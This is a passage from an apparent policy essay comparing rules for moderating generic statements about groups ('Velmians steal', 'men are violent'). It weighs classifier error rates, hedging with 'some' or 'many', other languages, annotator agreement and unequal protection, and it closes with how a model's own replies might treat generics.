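The 2% is probably the most optimistic of these assumptions. One of Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of non-hateful tweets, and at that rate the trait rule would block nearly 99,000 acceptable posts in the 5% case. The trait rule would still block fewer of them than the form rule unless it wrongly flagged more than about 24%.

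A more accurate generics classifier would hardly improve the form rule. Even with a perfect one, the rule would block 232,750 acceptable posts along with all 12,250 harmful ones, because most generics are acceptable on this assumption.

Recognizing generics could still be useful as a quick first filter that doesn't itself penalize posts. If a platform sent only the 245,000 marked posts to the ten-question checklist, the work would take about three and a half days on one graphics card instead of 14. But the filter would miss 28% of the generics, along with damaging claims that include "many" or "some".

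### Adding "many", "some" or a source

Anyone who learns that a platform blocks "Velmians steal" can write "many Velmians steal" instead. This always evades the form rule, and it evades the score rule if the model detects that the sentence covers only a subset. The trait rule covers "many" and "some" but does not cover "40% of Velmians steal". Adding figures to the rule would block that sentence, but it would also block honest crime statistics.

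Evasion isn't always a failure, though, because someone who changes "Velmians steal" to "some Velmians steal" has made a weaker claim, and some readers may draw a weaker conclusion. Lommel and colleagues' raters judged far fewer stereotypes abusive when they were worded with "some", although the stereotypes had no obviously negative wording. "Many" is worse for the people described, because it leaves readers to imagine a large number and lets the speaker easily back down if anyone asks what the number is.

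To exclude empty hedges, a stricter version of the exemption in BAIT could require a claim to name the people studied, the place and time, and the comparison group. "In 2024, 3% of adult Velmians in Oslo had a theft conviction, compared with 2% of other adults there" would qualify, but "studies show that Velmians steal" would not. Specific details are easier to check than a vague reference to research, even if a liar invents them. The requirement would be unreasonable for a woman who describes her own experience of violence, so there must be other ways to qualify for an exemption.

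### Other languages

The score rule depends partly on English articles. Görge and colleagues treat "a girl" as a generic target and "the girl" as a specific one. Neither this distinction nor the Oversight Board's advice about "the" carries over to every language. Mandarin has no articles and usually doesn't mark the plural, so the same bare noun can mean "the dog", "a dog" or "dogs" depending on the rest of the sentence. A form rule written for English would need new instructions and tests for each language.

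The trait rule works better across languages, because a model can recognize an accusation of theft in any language it handles well. But models handle some languages better than others. OpenAI tested the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, it got 84% right in French and 60% in Yoruba. The questions didn't test classification, but a model that is weaker in a language will probably also moderate text in that language less well.

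Research may be slow to close the gap. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) note in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* that most work on gender bias covers English and other languages with plenty of data.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators using the scoring scheme agreed with a kappa of 0.96, while those looking for stereotyping in the news reached 0.53. The texts and tasks also differed, so the rules don't explain the whole gap, but it is consistent with the table of seven sentences. People can agree more easily that a sentence has no quantifier than that it stereotypes anyone, but only stereotyping is close to what a policy is meant to prevent.

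If a platform responded by choosing the rule with the highest agreement, its reviewers would consistently answer the wrong question. It could instead remove a post only when several reviewers reach the same verdict, and add a note or do nothing when they split. Even then, agreement is no evidence that reviewers are right if they all followed the same flawed instructions, as the two reviewers who made all seven identical verdicts on the Swedish post did.

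A company could also use the classifier to monitor posts instead of blocking them. Cignarella and colleagues suggest that finding stereotypes early could help people counteract bias before it turns into hate or violence. If posts calling Velmians thieves suddenly increased, a platform might assign more reviewers to threats against Velmians without removing those posts. False positives do less damage in monitoring because a miscounted post isn't taken down. But monitoring requires tracking what people say about a group, which a government could misuse.

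### Equal rules for unequal groups

All four flagging rules treat "men are violent" the same way as "violent" said of a small minority. The xList-Hate examples label an insult to men as a whole derogatory, dehumanizing and an encouragement to exclude them. Critics of equal treatment can reply that men seldom lose an apartment because a landlord has read such an insult, while members of a minority may lose one because a landlord has read that their group is criminal. If the rule exists to prevent discrimination, it makes sense to weigh the same words differently depending on the group.

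It is hard to decide who needs the extra protection. Men as a group have more power than women in most countries, but a poor immigrant man may have less than the woman writing about him. Velmians could be a wealthy majority in one country and a persecuted minority in another. If a company ranks groups, those it ranks as needing less protection will accuse it of bias, and some of the accusations will be fair. When Meta considered protecting gender less strictly, many women's groups preferred to keep the equal rule.

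Basing the rule on risk would avoid permanently ranking groups. The same clause could apply to every group, with stricter enforcement where there is evidence of current danger, such as attacks on Velmian shops that week. This would sometimes protect a majority, and it would give the company a reason it could state publicly. But it would do little about the slow effect of stereotypes on hiring or housing, which was the strongest reason for treating groups differently.

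### Blocking a post and writing a reply

The context rule is impractical for removing posts but well suited to a model's own replies. If a platform wrongly blocks a post, its author loses the chance to say something and may have to appeal, whereas a model's choice of words silences nobody. A developer can therefore ask a model to avoid many generics that a platform should leave up.

A moderator has to guess which claim a user is making with "immigrants commit crimes", whereas a model writing about immigrants can choose its claim and look up the figures first. The model also has less excuse for vagueness, since writing a longer sentence takes almost no extra computation. If it answers the same question for thousands of people, any misleading generic it tends to use will reach all of them.

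A platform's rule for removing posts could therefore closely follow the part of the checklist that requires a severe feature, such as a call for exclusion or an accusation that marks a whole group as dangerous. It could leave "women are nurturing" and "autistic people avoid eye contact" alone. A model's specification could allow both sentences but have the model mention variation within the group when a user might act on the claim. For example, the model should tell a teacher who asks how to help an autistic pupil that some autistic people make eye contact, but it doesn't need to discuss gender roles when someone asks for a birthday poem about a nurturing mother.

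That condition matters because a model that qualifies every generic will be tiresome and sometimes wrong, for example if it puts "some" in front of "Black Americans face discrimination in housing". The context rule should also let the model say that it has no reliable number, so that the rule doesn't push it to invent one.

Users also ask models to edit or translate their writing, and the text remains theirs. If a user asks a model to fix the grammar in an essay that contains "men are violent", the model can do so and point out that a reader may take the sentence to mean most men. Replacing the sentence without asking would change the user's speech, and the reasons for a narrow rule apply to that change too.
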